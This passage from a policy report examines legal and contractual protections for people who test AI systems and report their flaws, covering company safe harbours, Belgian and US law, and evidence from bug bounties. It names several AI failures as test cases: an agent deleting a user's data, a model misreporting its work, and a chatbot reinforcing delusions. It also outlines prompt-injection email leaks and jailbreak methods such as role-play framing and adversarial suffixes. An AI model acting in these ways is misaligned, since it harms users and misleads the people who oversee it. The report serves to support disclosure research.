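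Other companies and individuals also keep their own legal claims. A test may expose another user's messages or affect a supplier's servers, and neither the user nor the supplier agreed to the safe harbour. *Safe Harbor*, a template published by the open-source project disclose.io, explicitly limits the promise to "legal claims under the control of the organization".

Foreign courts apply their own law, including their own view of whose permission a tester needs. disclose.io's catalogue of legal threats, *Research Threats*, includes the case of a programmer who found a vulnerability while analysing software from the German company Modern Solution for a customer. The company denied the flaw, and a court fined him €3,000 for unauthorised access to third-party computer systems and spying on data. A safe harbour from Modern Solution might have helped him, but the court would still have decided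 whether the company's permission was enough. Testers outside the United States also have to consider American law. It isn't directly enforceable abroad, but appearing to break it can still cause them trouble, according to a guide from the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024).

A statute can bind prosecutors, as Belgium's does, but it too stops at the border.

### The five test cases

Suppose the company behind each of the five failures had adopted HackerOne's AI statement.

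**(a) Hidden text makes an agent leak a user's email.** This counts as vulnerability research. The tester should attack her own mailbox, because copying other people's sensitive data suggests bad faith. Brave's demonstration also used Reddit and Gmail, and Perplexity can't authorise tests on either. Making a rival browser wouldn't disqualify Brave, because the statement's example concerns duplicating a system to compete with it, and Brave only tested Perplexity's.

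**(b) An agent deletes a user's data.** A deletion that nobody wanted is an unintended outcome. Someone who runs into it during ordinary work has probably broken no rule, so she needs a safe harbour only if she tries to reproduce it. She should do that on a disposable database to avoid unnecessary damage.

**(c) A chatbot reinforces a delusion.** A tester might reproduce this by posing as a deluded user for several weeks. The waiver should cover any terms that forbid this. Recruiting actually vulnerable people would probably fail the requirement to avoid harm. If the company had deliberately made its chatbot agreeable, it might argue that the outcome was intended. The tester would then have to reply that the definition also covers a "potential flaw".

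**(d) A model ranks CVs differently by name.** Job applicants are at risk here, but recruiters use the system, so a company could argue that an audit on behalf of applicants doesn't promote the safety of "those who use such AI system". The tester could answer that fair ranking is part of the system's safety, or that recruiters need to know if a tool may be leading them to break the law. Both answers are reasonable, but she shouldn't have to depend on them. She would also need to keep fictitious candidates away from real recruiters and find out whether the company controls the model or licenses it from someone else.

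**(e) A model misreports its work.** This is clearly an unintended outcome. Ordinary tasks are enough to test for it, but the tester must run a great many to measure how often it happens. If the traffic looks suspicious and the company closes her account, the statement gives her no express remedy.

The definition thus covers failures without an attacker fairly well, except those that mainly hurt people who never use the system. The developers' own wording would give most of these tests much less protection.

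### What the developers promise in their own words

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical vulnerabilities in its websites and apps, and excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic's bounty policy, published on HackerOne in May 2026, also excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Both documents invite people to email such findings, but Anthropic's promise not to take legal action covers people who "research and disclose vulnerabilities in accordance with this Policy". Someone who emails a jailbreak therefore has no clear protection from legal action for having found it. Of the five cases, only (a) has much chance of being protected, and only if Anthropic treats it as a weakness in the product rather than a problem with the model's responses.

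Even for vulnerabilities, Anthropic's promise applies only if, in Anthropic's "sole determination", the tester made a good-faith effort, although the company generally presumes good faith in those who follow its rules. Anthropic doesn't declare the research authorised or waive its terms of service. It also requires testers to comply with all applicable laws, but their compliance may depend on being authorised.

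Anthropic can change its policy at any time, but vulnerabilities that a tester disclosed before the change stay under the old terms. HackerOne's statement lacks this protection, which covers a tester once she has sent her report but not while she is still testing.

OpenAI invites "responsible vulnerability research" on its disclosure page. The page contains no promise not to sue and refers readers to the bounty programme for detailed rules. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that when the programme opened that year, its rules offered a safe harbour, except to anyone who used extortion or threats. In 2024, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety. An OpenAI help page also refers testers to a policy on how to request authorisation for testing.

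OpenAI now also runs a bounty for safety problems. The company excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns, and may consider flaws outside its listed categories "on a case-by-case basis". A tester may therefore not learn whether an unusual finding is in scope until she has done the work. OpenAI's usage policies also forbid unsolicited safety testing, so she would do well to get written permission first.

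Google's general reward rules, as they stood in February 2025, include no promise not to sue. Google tells testers that their work "must not violate any law". It also says it can't authorise tests of systems belonging to its suppliers or cloud customers, which implies that it does authorise tests of its own. A tester could build a defence on that, but an explicit statement would be safer. Unusually, Google also warns that it can't guarantee to restore an account it disables because of the tests, so it recommends creating one just for testing.

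GitHub, which makes the Copilot coding assistant, makes the fullest promise of the four. It declares research that follows its bounty policy "authorized" under the CFAA, the DMCA and other computer-use laws. It also waives conflicting site policies, and promises not to sue or notify law enforcement over accidental or good-faith violations. Because GitHub can't bind other companies, it won't pass on even anonymous details of a report that affects one until that company has agreed in writing not to pursue the tester. But GitHub reserves the "sole right" to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith.

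| | Scope | Who judges good faith | Accounts | Changes and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne AI statement | Flaws and unintended outcomes in the adopter's AI systems | Nobody named | No express promise | No rule in the statement; guidance opposes retroactive removal |
| OpenAI disclosure page | Security vulnerabilities; a separate bounty covers some safety flaws | Nobody named | No promise | No rule on the page |
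| Anthropic | Technical vulnerabilities, not model behaviour | Anthropic alone | No promise | Can change at any time, but earlier reports keep the old terms |
| Google general rules | Technical vulnerabilities in its products | Nobody named | May not restore disabled accounts | Can cancel at any time |
| GitHub | Research that follows its bounty policy | GitHub alone | Waives conflicting site policies; no express promise | No rule in the safe harbour |

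None of the five texts contains a technical safe harbour, which would protect testers from account suspension, although testers have more reason to expect a suspension than a lawsuit. The companies rarely sue, and they have been more willing to give up that option than the power to close accounts, which they use all the time.

If companies adopted standard wording unchanged, testers wouldn't have to compare policies like these. The usual definition of good-faith security research requires testers to avoid harming individuals or the public. IBM (2025) extended this to avoiding harm to IBM and added other requirements. A company with such a rule could argue that an embarrassing finding harms it.

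HackerOne named no adopters of its AI safe harbour at the launch and gave no number, so uptake is hard to establish. The nearest figure is for its older Gold Standard safe harbour, which pwnkit found in 171 (29%) of the 590 programmes it could see, though pwnkit keeps its raw data private. Uptake of the AI version is probably lower, because companies have to opt in to it, while HackerOne switches the Gold Standard on by default for new programmes.

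Anthropic, a HackerOne customer, doesn't appear to have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne's record of the disclosure programme that Anthropic closed in May (Anthropic, 2026) marks it as covered by the Gold Standard but leaves the AI field blank. The record of the bounty programme that replaced it leaves both fields blank. A blank may mean only that nobody filled in the field, but the bounty programme's policy uses Anthropic's own safe harbour wording rather than HackerOne's.

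### Does legal risk keep flaws unreported?

The best numbers on premise 1, that legal and account risk keeps flaws unreported, come from conventional security research. In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) tested whether companies would give researchers permission to test their products. They chose one product from each of 75 companies selling consumer electronics or software. Two academics and two independent researchers, all with established reputations, wrote from their own email accounts to ask for permission. About half the letters mentioned the DMCA, which made no statistically significant difference.

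The team had 53 results after excluding companies that may never have received the request and exchanges that the team broke off, usually because the company wanted a phone call. Fifteen companies gave permission, five refused, ten began a conversation that petered out, and 23 never replied. Only two of the fifteen attached no conditions. Most wanted advance warning of the findings, four wanted editorial control over what the researchers published, and two required a non-disclosure agreement.

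The academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies, and the independent researchers from 2 of 20. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues suggest that companies may see academics as more willing to coordinate disclosure, and may worry about how it would look to threaten a university. The mix of companies may also explain some of the gap. Fifteen of the academics' 33 had a public disclosure policy, compared with three of the independents' 20, and companies with policies seemed somewhat more willing to agree. Only four people made the requests, so their personal reputations could also have mattered.

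Still, the result supports published safe harbours over individual permission. A published promise applies equally to a professor and a freelancer, and neither has to wait for a reply. OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions for specific partners are more like the letters in the experiment, and may favour the same people.

The team also surveyed researchers from public mailing lists about vulnerabilities. They invited 1,369 people and got 110 usable responses. Of these, 49% had feared legal action over their work, and about half of that group had changed or abandoned a project because of it. About 22% had received a legal threat, but only two had been sued. When asked directly, 38% agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a particular target. One respondent wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade". Others went ahead anyway, sometimes anonymously.

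These percentages are unreliable because the response rate was only 8%. People who had received threats may have been more likely to respond, while those who had left the field were less likely to be on the mailing lists. To avoid leading respondents, the researchers mixed the legal question with four about other obstacles, such as a lack of data or computing equipment. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly about legal concerns as about the other obstacles.

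A later study, *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026), describes how legal risk affects researchers. It drew on 36 researchers who had experienced legal risk in Britain or the United States, and eight professionals who support such researchers. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. Some had abandoned projects or avoided whole subjects, and others had kept vulnerabilities to themselves for fear of the consequences. One of them turned down a large sum from a stranger who wanted to buy the vulnerabilities he or she had collected. Because Park and Thomas sought out people who had experienced legal risk, they could not estimate how many researchers never do. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* notes that many academics don't consider legal risk.

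Premise 1 therefore holds for a substantial minority of security researchers, and probably for some AI testers, who do similar work under stricter terms of service. It is less certain for ordinary customers who find a flaw, because those who have never heard of the CFAA are unlikely to fear it.

The interviews partly support premise 2. Pisaniello and colleagues report that researchers named contract law as a legal risk far more often than any other, ahead of the CFAA and the DMCA. Terms of service are the only source of risk that a company can remove entirely by itself, and Pisaniello and colleagues recommend that companies consider voluntary pledges not to threaten good-faith researchers. But the researchers doubted that recent improvements would last, because many rest on informal decisions or non-binding guidance. A company can withdraw its safe harbour for future tests on its own, without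 the legislative vote that repealing a statute requires.

Neither study compared the number of reports before and after a company adopted a safe harbour, so the effect on reporting is unknown. HackerOne could measure it by comparing programmes that adopt the AI version of its safe harbour statement with similar ones that don't, but it would have to count reports about model behaviour separately. Adopting the statement doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company can promise not to sue researchers for testing a model for bias and still close every report of bias as out of scope.

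## What a legal right to test gives

A statute doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. But "a legal right to test" can mean several things, and most laws described that way give testers less than the phrase suggests.

### Four things a law could grant

Consider again the customer whose chatbot wrote a recruitment message for an extremist group. A law could help her in four ways:

- **Immunity:** nobody may prosecute or sue her for testing in good faith.
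- **Access:** the company has to let her test the system, and can't close her account for doing so.
- **Publication:** she may tell the public what she found, even if the company objects.
- **An answer:** the company has to read her report and respond to it.

A researcher could have immunity, access or the right to publish without the others. Immunity is of little use once the company has closed her account, because she can no longer test its system. If she has immunity and access but can't publish, the company can acknowledge her report and leave the flaw unfixed.

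Most existing laws grant only immunity because they grew out of laws against hacking, and the simplest way for a legislator to help researchers is to write an exception to the offence. The other three would require a company to act or to accept something it dislikes.

Legislators have occasionally gone further. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines, and they must commit to publishing their results free of charge. But the right covers data for studying risks such as the spread of illegal content, and doesn't entitle a customer to test a chatbot.

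### Belgium's procedure

Until 2023, hacking a Belgian system without its owner's permission was a crime, even if the hacker meant well. That year Belgium legalised it under certain conditions (DLA Piper, *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law*, 2023). A law of April 2024, which implements the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, now governs the procedure. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority that receives the reports, explains the conditions in detail.

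Suppose a student in Ghent suspects that a hospital's booking site lets patients see each other's appointments. She doesn't need the hospital's consent to check. But she would need a written agreement in advance to test the systems of some sensitive bodies, including the police, the Ministry of Defence, the intelligence services, the courts, the largest nuclear sites and the centre itself.

Her methods must be necessary and proportionate. She could open two accounts of her own and try to see one from the other. If that weren't enough, she might be justified in entering a part of the system that is closed to her, copying a little data or using hacking tools. Once she has shown that the flaw exists, she has to stop, even if she could get further. The centre's examples of disproportionate methods include malware, phishing, guessing passwords by brute force, deleting data and flooding a site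 with traffic.

She must send a short notice to both the hospital and the centre within 24 hours of discovering the flaw. A full report, with precise steps to reproduce the problem, is due within 72 hours. Both periods start when she should reasonably have known that she had found a flaw, which allows her some time to check. If she misses either deadline, she loses her protection. The 2023 law required her only to report as soon as possible, so the newer rules are clearer but easier to break.

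She may not ask the hospital for money unless it agreed beforehand to pay, for instance through a bounty programme. She needs the centre's consent to publish details of the flaw or share them with anyone outside the research, but she can still talk in general terms about that type of flaw.

If she wants to publish, she makes a formal request to the centre, which consults her and the hospital. The centre considers how severe the flaw is, how easily others could find it and whether the hospital has fixed it. If the centre hasn't decided within 90 days, she may assume it doesn't object.

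In return, the law gives her a defence to a list of offences that includes unauthorised access, interception and tampering with data. The centre says the protection covers both criminal and civil law. The centre reviews whether she met the conditions, with the public prosecutor's help where needed, but only the courts can make the final decision. It therefore advises testers to keep logs of what they did and, where possible, to identify themselves to the organisation during the test. They can also report anonymously.

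The student therefore gets immunity and part of a right to publish, out of the four possible grants. The centre acknowledges her report but doesn't have to verify it, and the procedure sets no deadline for the hospital to reply or repair anything.

The publication rule is stricter than ordinary coordinated disclosure, because a public body decides whether the tester can publish, and her 90 days begin only when she asks. But she is better off than a tester whose bounty programme requires the company's permission, because the centre has less reason than the hospital to hide an embarrassing flaw and can't block her by staying silent.

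The law has also become harder for organisations to avoid. DLA Piper reports that under the centre's 2023 guidance, someone testing an organisation with a published disclosure policy could go to the centre only if the organisation couldn't be reached or didn't respond in a reasonable time. The firm gave this as a reason to adopt a policy, which would help keep reports internal until the flaw was fixed. The centre now invites testers to follow such policies as far as possible, but lets them use the legal procedure instead.

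### Belgian law and the five test cases

The Belgian law defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a digital product or service "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". EU law defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm computer systems, their users or other people. A circumstance need not involve an attacker, so a lawyer could argue that ordinary use can "exploit" a weakness. That argument would be bold, because the offences the law excuses are those committed by someone breaking into a system.

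Case (a), in which hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak a user's email, fits the definition easily. To stay proportionate, the tester should plant the text on her own page, target her own mailbox and stop after the first leaked message.

Case (b), in which the agent deletes a user's data, fits if she can show that an outsider could trigger the deletion, perhaps with similar hidden text. If the agent deletes the data through its own mistake, she has to rely on the bold argument.

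The chatbot that reinforces a delusion (c) and the model that misreports its work (e) probably fall outside the definition, since nobody is exploiting anything. In case (d), where a model ranks CVs differently by name, an applicant could exploit the bias by changing his name, but a court is unlikely to consider him a cyber threat.

Belgian law therefore clearly covers one of the five cases and may cover another. HackerOne's voluntary AI statement covers nearly all of them. A statute's definitions are harder to change than a company's, which is an advantage if they are generous and a drawback if they are not.

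The gap matters less than it seems for cases (c) to (e). A tester who asks a chatbot the same question 200 times isn't breaking into anything, so she may never need a defence to a hacking charge. She is more likely to breach the terms of service and lose her account, and the Belgian procedure does little about either. The centre's list of acts that may be proportionate includes breach of a contractual duty of confidentiality but no other breach of contract, and nothing in the procedure stops a company from banning her.

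A bigger problem is that the law protects research only on products, systems and networks located in Belgium, wherever the company has its headquarters. If any part of the system is abroad, foreign law may apply too. Someone in Ghent who types a prompt into a commercial chatbot usually can't tell which country's data centre will process it. She could test an open model on her own laptop in Belgium, but she would hardly need immunity for that.

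The deadlines also suit software better than models. A leaked email is obvious at once, but a bias in ranking shows up only after many runs and some statistical analysis, so it isn't clear when she "should reasonably have known" about it. It is also hard to give precise steps to reproduce a failure that happens once in fifty attempts. And if the same prompt works against four companies' chatbots, she has to notify each company separately.

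### The American charging policy

Instead of a procedure like Belgium's, the United States has an instruction to prosecutors under the CFAA and a temporary exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA.

In May 2022, the U.S. Justice Department instructed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith.

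This is a policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress. Companies can still sue under the same Act, and JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* concludes that researchers can't rely on the policy for firm assurance. *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), from the digital rights group EFF, adds that the policy doesn't affect state hacking laws, some of which are broader than the federal one. Compared with Belgian law, the policy gives the tester only part of the immunity and no procedure to follow, though she also avoids the 24-hour deadline.

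The policy is also limited to security research, although in 2024 the department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law.

### The copyright exemption

Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from section 1201, and the Librarian of Congress may adopt those the Register of Copyrights recommends. Good-faith security research has an exemption, which covers software on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired or on a computer whose owner or operator has authorised the work.

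This works well for someone who buys a smart lock and takes it apart. But a commercial chatbot runs on the company's computers, so the tester still needs the company's authorisation, which she was hoping not to need.

The exemption is likely to be renewed at the next review, which would extend it to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists it, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices.

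The Copyright Office, however, denied an exemption for AI research in its 2024 rulemaking. Jonathan Weiss had petitioned for an exemption covering research into bias in generative AI. It would also have protected researchers who shared their findings and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (which lobbies for legal protection of security research) and a group of academics wanted to extend it to other harmful outputs.

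The opponents included the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that such a broad exemption would cover disc players with built-in AI.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recognised the value of the researchers' work and found that their use of the software probably didn't infringe copyright. But she recommended refusing the exemption because they hadn't shown that section 1201 was what hindered their work.

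### Whether a jailbreak is circumvention

The researchers had named three kinds of barrier, and Perlmutter considered whether each was an access control and whether getting past it counted as circumvention.

User accounts came closest, because a login is a textbook access control and a researcher who hacked past one could break the law. But the researchers described opening new accounts after a ban, using a different card and phone number, or borrowing a colleague's account. A login system works as intended when someone enters a valid password, and most district courts have held that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even if the user had no permission to use them.

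Rate limits cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. Perlmutter thought they didn't control access in the sense the statute requires, because users only have to slow down, not enter a password or any other information. She pointed out that one way around the limits, programming longer and longer pauses between requests, is closer to obeying them than evading them. OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this.

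That left the safeguards, which she divided into three types. Filters check a model's inputs and outputs. Hidden instructions, which the company adds to each prompt, steer the model towards harmless answers. Further training makes harmful answers less likely. None of these requires a key, a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through, and the line between permitted and forbidden requests is blurred.

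Even if the safeguards did control access, she doubted that a jailbreak circumvents them. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain a piece of malware but explains it when the user wraps the question in a role-play. The system processes both prompts in the same way. The user has defeated the safeguard's purpose without switching it off, and any punishment depends on how the company interprets its terms of service. She thought the closest case to traditional circumvention was adding a string of apparently random text to a request to make the model comply, but that even this might not bypass the model's training any more than a clever prompt does.

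This reasoning helps most testers more than the exemption would have, because an exemption lasts three years and covers only those who meet its conditions. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, whose Hacking Policy Council had asked for the clarification, concluded that researchers threatened under section 1201 may now have grounds to call the threat bogus.

But a court could disagree with Perlmutter. She based her view on what she called a thin record and wrote that the conduct "does not seem to qualify" as circumvention. A company could also cite the later SearchGuard ruling.

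Her view also doesn't help researchers who have to break encryption. If a researcher buys an AI-equipped camera and decrypts its software to find out whether a burglar could disable it, the security exemption covers the work. Testing whether the camera recognises dark-skinned faces less reliably isn't security research, and the center thinks section 1201 probably still forbids this sort of decryption for non-security purposes.

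### What the refusal shows about access

Perlmutter relied partly on the researchers' own evidence. *MasterKey*, one of the papers they cited, tested jailbreaks on popular chatbots but left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. The paper did not mention any fear of the law. The other main example was the artist Reid Southen. After Midjourney banned him, he opened two more accounts and finished the project.

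Legal risk may still deter research in ways neither case shows, since people who drop a project because of it seldom publish a paper explaining why. But both cases suggest that many AI testers would be no better off with immunity alone, because they also need access. The Copyright Office has no power to grant access, and a lawyer for the opponents told the hearing that the office can't immunise researchers against breach of contract.

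Other parts of the government were more sympathetic. Law360 reported that the NTIA would have supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also praised research into AI safety and trustworthiness. Perlmutter suggested that Congress might wish to act.

Researchers could try again in the current round. Petitions were due in August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office has sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. That overview doesn't list all ten, so AI research may or may not be among them. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027.

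Any new petition for AI research would have to show that section 1201 itself had stopped someone, which would be hard because the Register found that the section probably doesn't cover the usual techniques. Decrypting AI software on devices looks like the most promising basis for one.

### Portugal, Germany and Britain

Portugal followed Belgium in December 2025 with Decree-Law 125/2025, which implements NIS2 and also added an exemption to the country's cybercrime law. To qualify, a tester must aim only to find vulnerabilities that she didn't create and to improve security by disclosing them. She must report them at once to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and delete any data she obtained within ten days of the repair. She may not profit beyond her normal pay. The law bans much the same methods as Belgium's.

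In November 2024, Germany's justice ministry published a draft law under which access to a computer system would not be unauthorised if the person meant to find a vulnerability and report it to someone who could deal with it, such as the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office. The governing coalition collapsed that month and the draft went no further. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised legal certainty for security researchers.

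Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities.

All three countries have focused on immunity and on security vulnerabilities. A tester with evidence that a model is biased or sycophantic would be covered only under a broad reading of any of these texts.

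| | Immunity | Access | Publication | An answer from the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian procedure | Yes, if the tester meets every condition | No | With the national centre's consent, or after 90 days without a decision | No |
| US charging policy | From federal hacking charges only, and not as a right | No | No | No |
| US copyright exemption | From section 1201 only | No | No | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | No | To platform data, for vetted researchers | Yes, researchers must commit to it | To data requests, not flaw reports |

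### How many reports the Belgian law produces

Belgium is the natural place to check whether a legal right to test brings in many reports that companies' own programmes miss. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Key figures 2025* (2026) gives a total of 219 "disclosed vulnerabilities" for the year.

It is unclear what that number counts, because the centre doesn't define the term. It also coordinates reports that arrive through companies' disclosure policies and bounty programmes, so the 219 may include reports from people who had the company's permission and didn't need the law. The centre doesn't compare the figure with the previous year's, although it does for ransomware incidents (slightly down, to 105) and compromised accounts (doubled, to 144).

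The centre also runs an annual hacking contest, Hack the Government, in which participants test selected public systems. The 2024 contest produced 84 unique reports, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Final event of #HTG2025 celebrates Belgium’s Ethical Hackers* (2025). In 2025, 39 professionals and 32 students sent in 266 reports over two weeks, and the centre had validated 74 unique ones by the day of the closing ceremony. If the year's total of 219 includes those 74, these 71 people produced about a third of it.

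The contest depended little on the legal right to test. Its targets included the police, Belgian Defence and the centre itself, which the law bars people from testing without a written agreement. Participants were invited, as they would be in a company's programme, and the contest had a deadline, awards for the winners and staff ready to read submissions.

That makes a good case for organised invitations, at least for ordinary software. The comparison isn't quite fair, though. Most of the flaws in the 2024 contest were cross-site scripting, a common type in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. People who test the same few systems also tend to find the same flaws, which may be why so many of the 2025 reports didn't become unique findings, although the centre was still checking some of them.

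A legal right to test matters most when an organisation would never hold a contest. Many of the companies that Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked for permission to test never replied. Belgian law lets a tester go ahead without an answer if the system is in Belgium. One report about a company that doesn't reply might be worth more than several about a website whose owner had asked for them, but a national total can't show how many reports were about such companies.

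To show what the law changed, the centre would have to publish the number of reports for several years before and after 2023. It would also have to say how many were made under the legal procedure and how many were about organisations with no disclosure policy of their own. The American exemption for security research is even harder to assess, because researchers who rely on it don't have to tell anyone.

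The Belgian procedure also requires a lot of work from testers, who get only protection in return. They have to document their methods, meet two deadlines within three days and keep quiet until the centre lets them speak. Anyone who wants to be paid needs an organisation that has agreed beforehand to pay them.

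## Who takes part in software bounties, and what higher payment changes

Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, pioneered the bug bounty in 1995. By 2023 the two largest bounty platforms hosted about 3,300 programmes. The history of bug bounties is the best evidence on premise 3, that payment draws effort that a legal right to test would not draw on its own. Nobody seems to have directly compared people who can earn a bounty with people who have only legal protection. Researchers have instead asked bug hunters what attracts them, and studied what happened when Google more than tripled its top reward.

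### What attracts and deters bug hunters

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, 159 hunters rated 54 factors that an earlier group of 56 had listed. Most were men under 30, and more came from South Asia than from any other region. More than half spent ten hours a week or less on bounties.

The researchers turned the ratings into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which compares items in pairs. If money scores *a* and reputation scores *b*, the chance that a hunter ranks money above reputation is *a*/(*a* + *b*). As benefits of bounty work, money scored 0.191 and reputation 0.048, so a hunter would rank money higher about 80% of the time. Learning scored 0.170, so a hunter would rank money above learning only about 53% of the time. Enjoyment came next, at 0.140.

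When choosing between programmes, hunters scored scope higher (0.156) than expected reward (0.120). Fifteen of the 24 hunters interviewed preferred a wide scope, mostly because more systems should contain more bugs. One hunter sometimes looked for programmes that paid nothing, because their bugs were easier to find.

The hunters also disagreed about which rewards matter. Three who specialised in severe bugs wanted large payments for those and cared less about the rest. Three others looked mainly at what a programme paid for low- and medium-severity bugs, because they thought they were unlikely to find more severe ones. A company that raises only its top reward gives hunters in the second group little reason to work harder.

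Slow or missing replies were the biggest deterrent, with a score of 0.130, followed by disappointing decisions on severity and payment. Legal threats ranked 15th of 16 challenges, with a score of 0.028. Yet a legal safe harbour ranked fourth of ten benefits, ahead of flexible hours and career prospects, and six interviewees wouldn't consider a programme without one. This is most likely because people who look for flaws through bounty programmes usually already have a promise not to sue, so they seldom worry about lawsuits. The survey could not reach people who had stayed out altogether because they feared a lawsuit.

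Premise 3 is harder to test because a bounty normally comes with permission to look for bugs, so some of the effort it attracts may be a response to the permission rather than to the payment.

### Who earns the money

In the same survey, 115 hunters reported their yearly income from bounties. Thirty-three made less than $1,000, 57 between $1,000 and about $30,000, 13 from there up to $75,000, and 12 $75,000 or more. The top 12 therefore earned at least $900,000 in total, and the bottom 33 earned less than $33,000.

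The true distribution is probably more unequal. The researchers found most of their respondents by messaging people who had recently had a bug report published, which left out those who had tried and failed. That group seems to be large, since the vast majority of newcomers to Google's main programme never find a bug that Google passes to its engineers (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*).

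Even successful hunters can work for weeks and earn nothing. They may find no bugs, or only ones that others have already reported, and programmes often pay only the first reporter. Four interviewees kept a full-time job for stability. One thought bounties could bring in more than $150,000 a year but considered the income too irregular to live on without savings.

For most people who take part in software bounties, the money is a supplement or a prize. A small group at the top makes a living from bounties, and Google's experiment with higher rewards mainly affected them.

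### Google's 2024 increase

Rewards in Google's main bounty programme barely changed between 2013 and July 2024, when Google raised the maximum from $31,337 to $101,010. A hunter could earn the maximum by showing, for example, that an attacker could run their own code on the servers behind Google's most sensitive services. Google raised rewards less for ordinary services and hardly at all for minor ones.

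Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google Research, had access to the company's internal records. They counted 957 vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024, either to the main programme or to a Cloud programme that split from it in October 2024. They left out duplicates and bugs found through grants and special events. For comparison, they used two Google programmes with unchanged reward tables, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software. In total, 199 researchers had reported 367 bugs to these two programmes.

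The researchers ended their study period at the end of 2024 because, as far as they knew, no major competitor had changed its bounty prices during the period, and AI tools for finding bugs had not yet become popular. A longer study would have had more data, but it would have been harder to separate the effect of Google's decision from other influences.

The number of bugs per month rose from about 35 to 48, an increase of 37%. This could have continued an earlier trend, so the researchers also used a regression discontinuity design. They fitted one line to the months before the change and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the lines in July 2024. If the number had been rising steadily all along, the lines would meet.

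The estimated jump was ten bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from eight fewer to 28 more, so there may have been no jump. A different test did find a break in July, but it measures only whether two lines fit the data better than one. Looking for a sudden jump could also miss a real effect, because a serious bug can take months to find and higher rewards might work gradually.

The overall increase also disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed bugs in Google's Cloud products, which had made up roughly 40% of the main programme's bugs before the split. Publicity for the new Cloud programme may have brought in some of the extra reports. But Google gave a large grant to a few top researchers in December 2024, which may have drawn them away from the rest of the programme and hidden a real increase. The evidence that higher rewards led researchers to report more bugs in total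 is therefore weak.

The evidence for valuable bugs is much better. Wang and colleagues measured value by *tier* (the importance of the affected system), *severity* (what an attacker could do with the bug), and a *high-merit* label for exceptionally good reports.

Google received three more top-tier bugs a month after the change. The published averages and shares imply a total of about six in the 18 months before it and about 20 in the six months after. This time the jump in July was statistically significant. High-merit bugs rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, but that jump just missed the usual threshold for significance. The comparison programmes had no significant rise in either kind of bug, and both of Google's increases remained when Cloud bugs were excluded.

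Some of this effort shifted from other parts of the programme. Bugs in ordinary Google services, the tier that includes most of YouTube, fell from about 29% of the total to 14%. Google may be content with this shift, since reports of less important bugs also take staff time.

### Better hunters, but no more of them

The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same after the payment increase, but a small group of them found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Established hunters also found more top-tier and high-merit bugs, which suggests that they already had the ability but had been spending their time on easier targets.

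Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing hunters into professionals and people who find bugs incidentally, such as while using a Google product. An incidental finder needs enough money to make writing up the bug worthwhile, but paying her more than that makes little difference because she wasn't looking for bugs. Professionals treat bounties as income and go where the pay is best.

This fits the numbers, but Wang and colleagues had no information about hunters' jobs or work for other companies. They could not tell whether the productive newcomers were more skilled than their predecessors or just tried harder. Some may have moved from a competitor's programme. If so, the public gained less than Google did, because the competitor lost their help. Google's own engineers might also have found some of the bugs eventually.

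### The cost of one more bug

*Elasticity* measures how strongly supply responds to price. Here it is the percentage change in the number of bugs reported divided by the percentage change in the average payment. If elasticity is 1, doubling the payment doubles the number of bugs reported. If it is below 1, the number of bugs reported rises by a smaller percentage than the payment.

Across all of Google's bugs, the average payment rose by 177% and the number of bugs rose by 37%, an elasticity of 0.21. The table gives the published figures and the cost per extra bug, which is calculated from those figures.

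| Bugs | Per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) | Cost of each extra bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.38 → 48.33 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) | About $11,500 |
| High or critical severity | 9.88 → 15.33 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) | About $17,100 |
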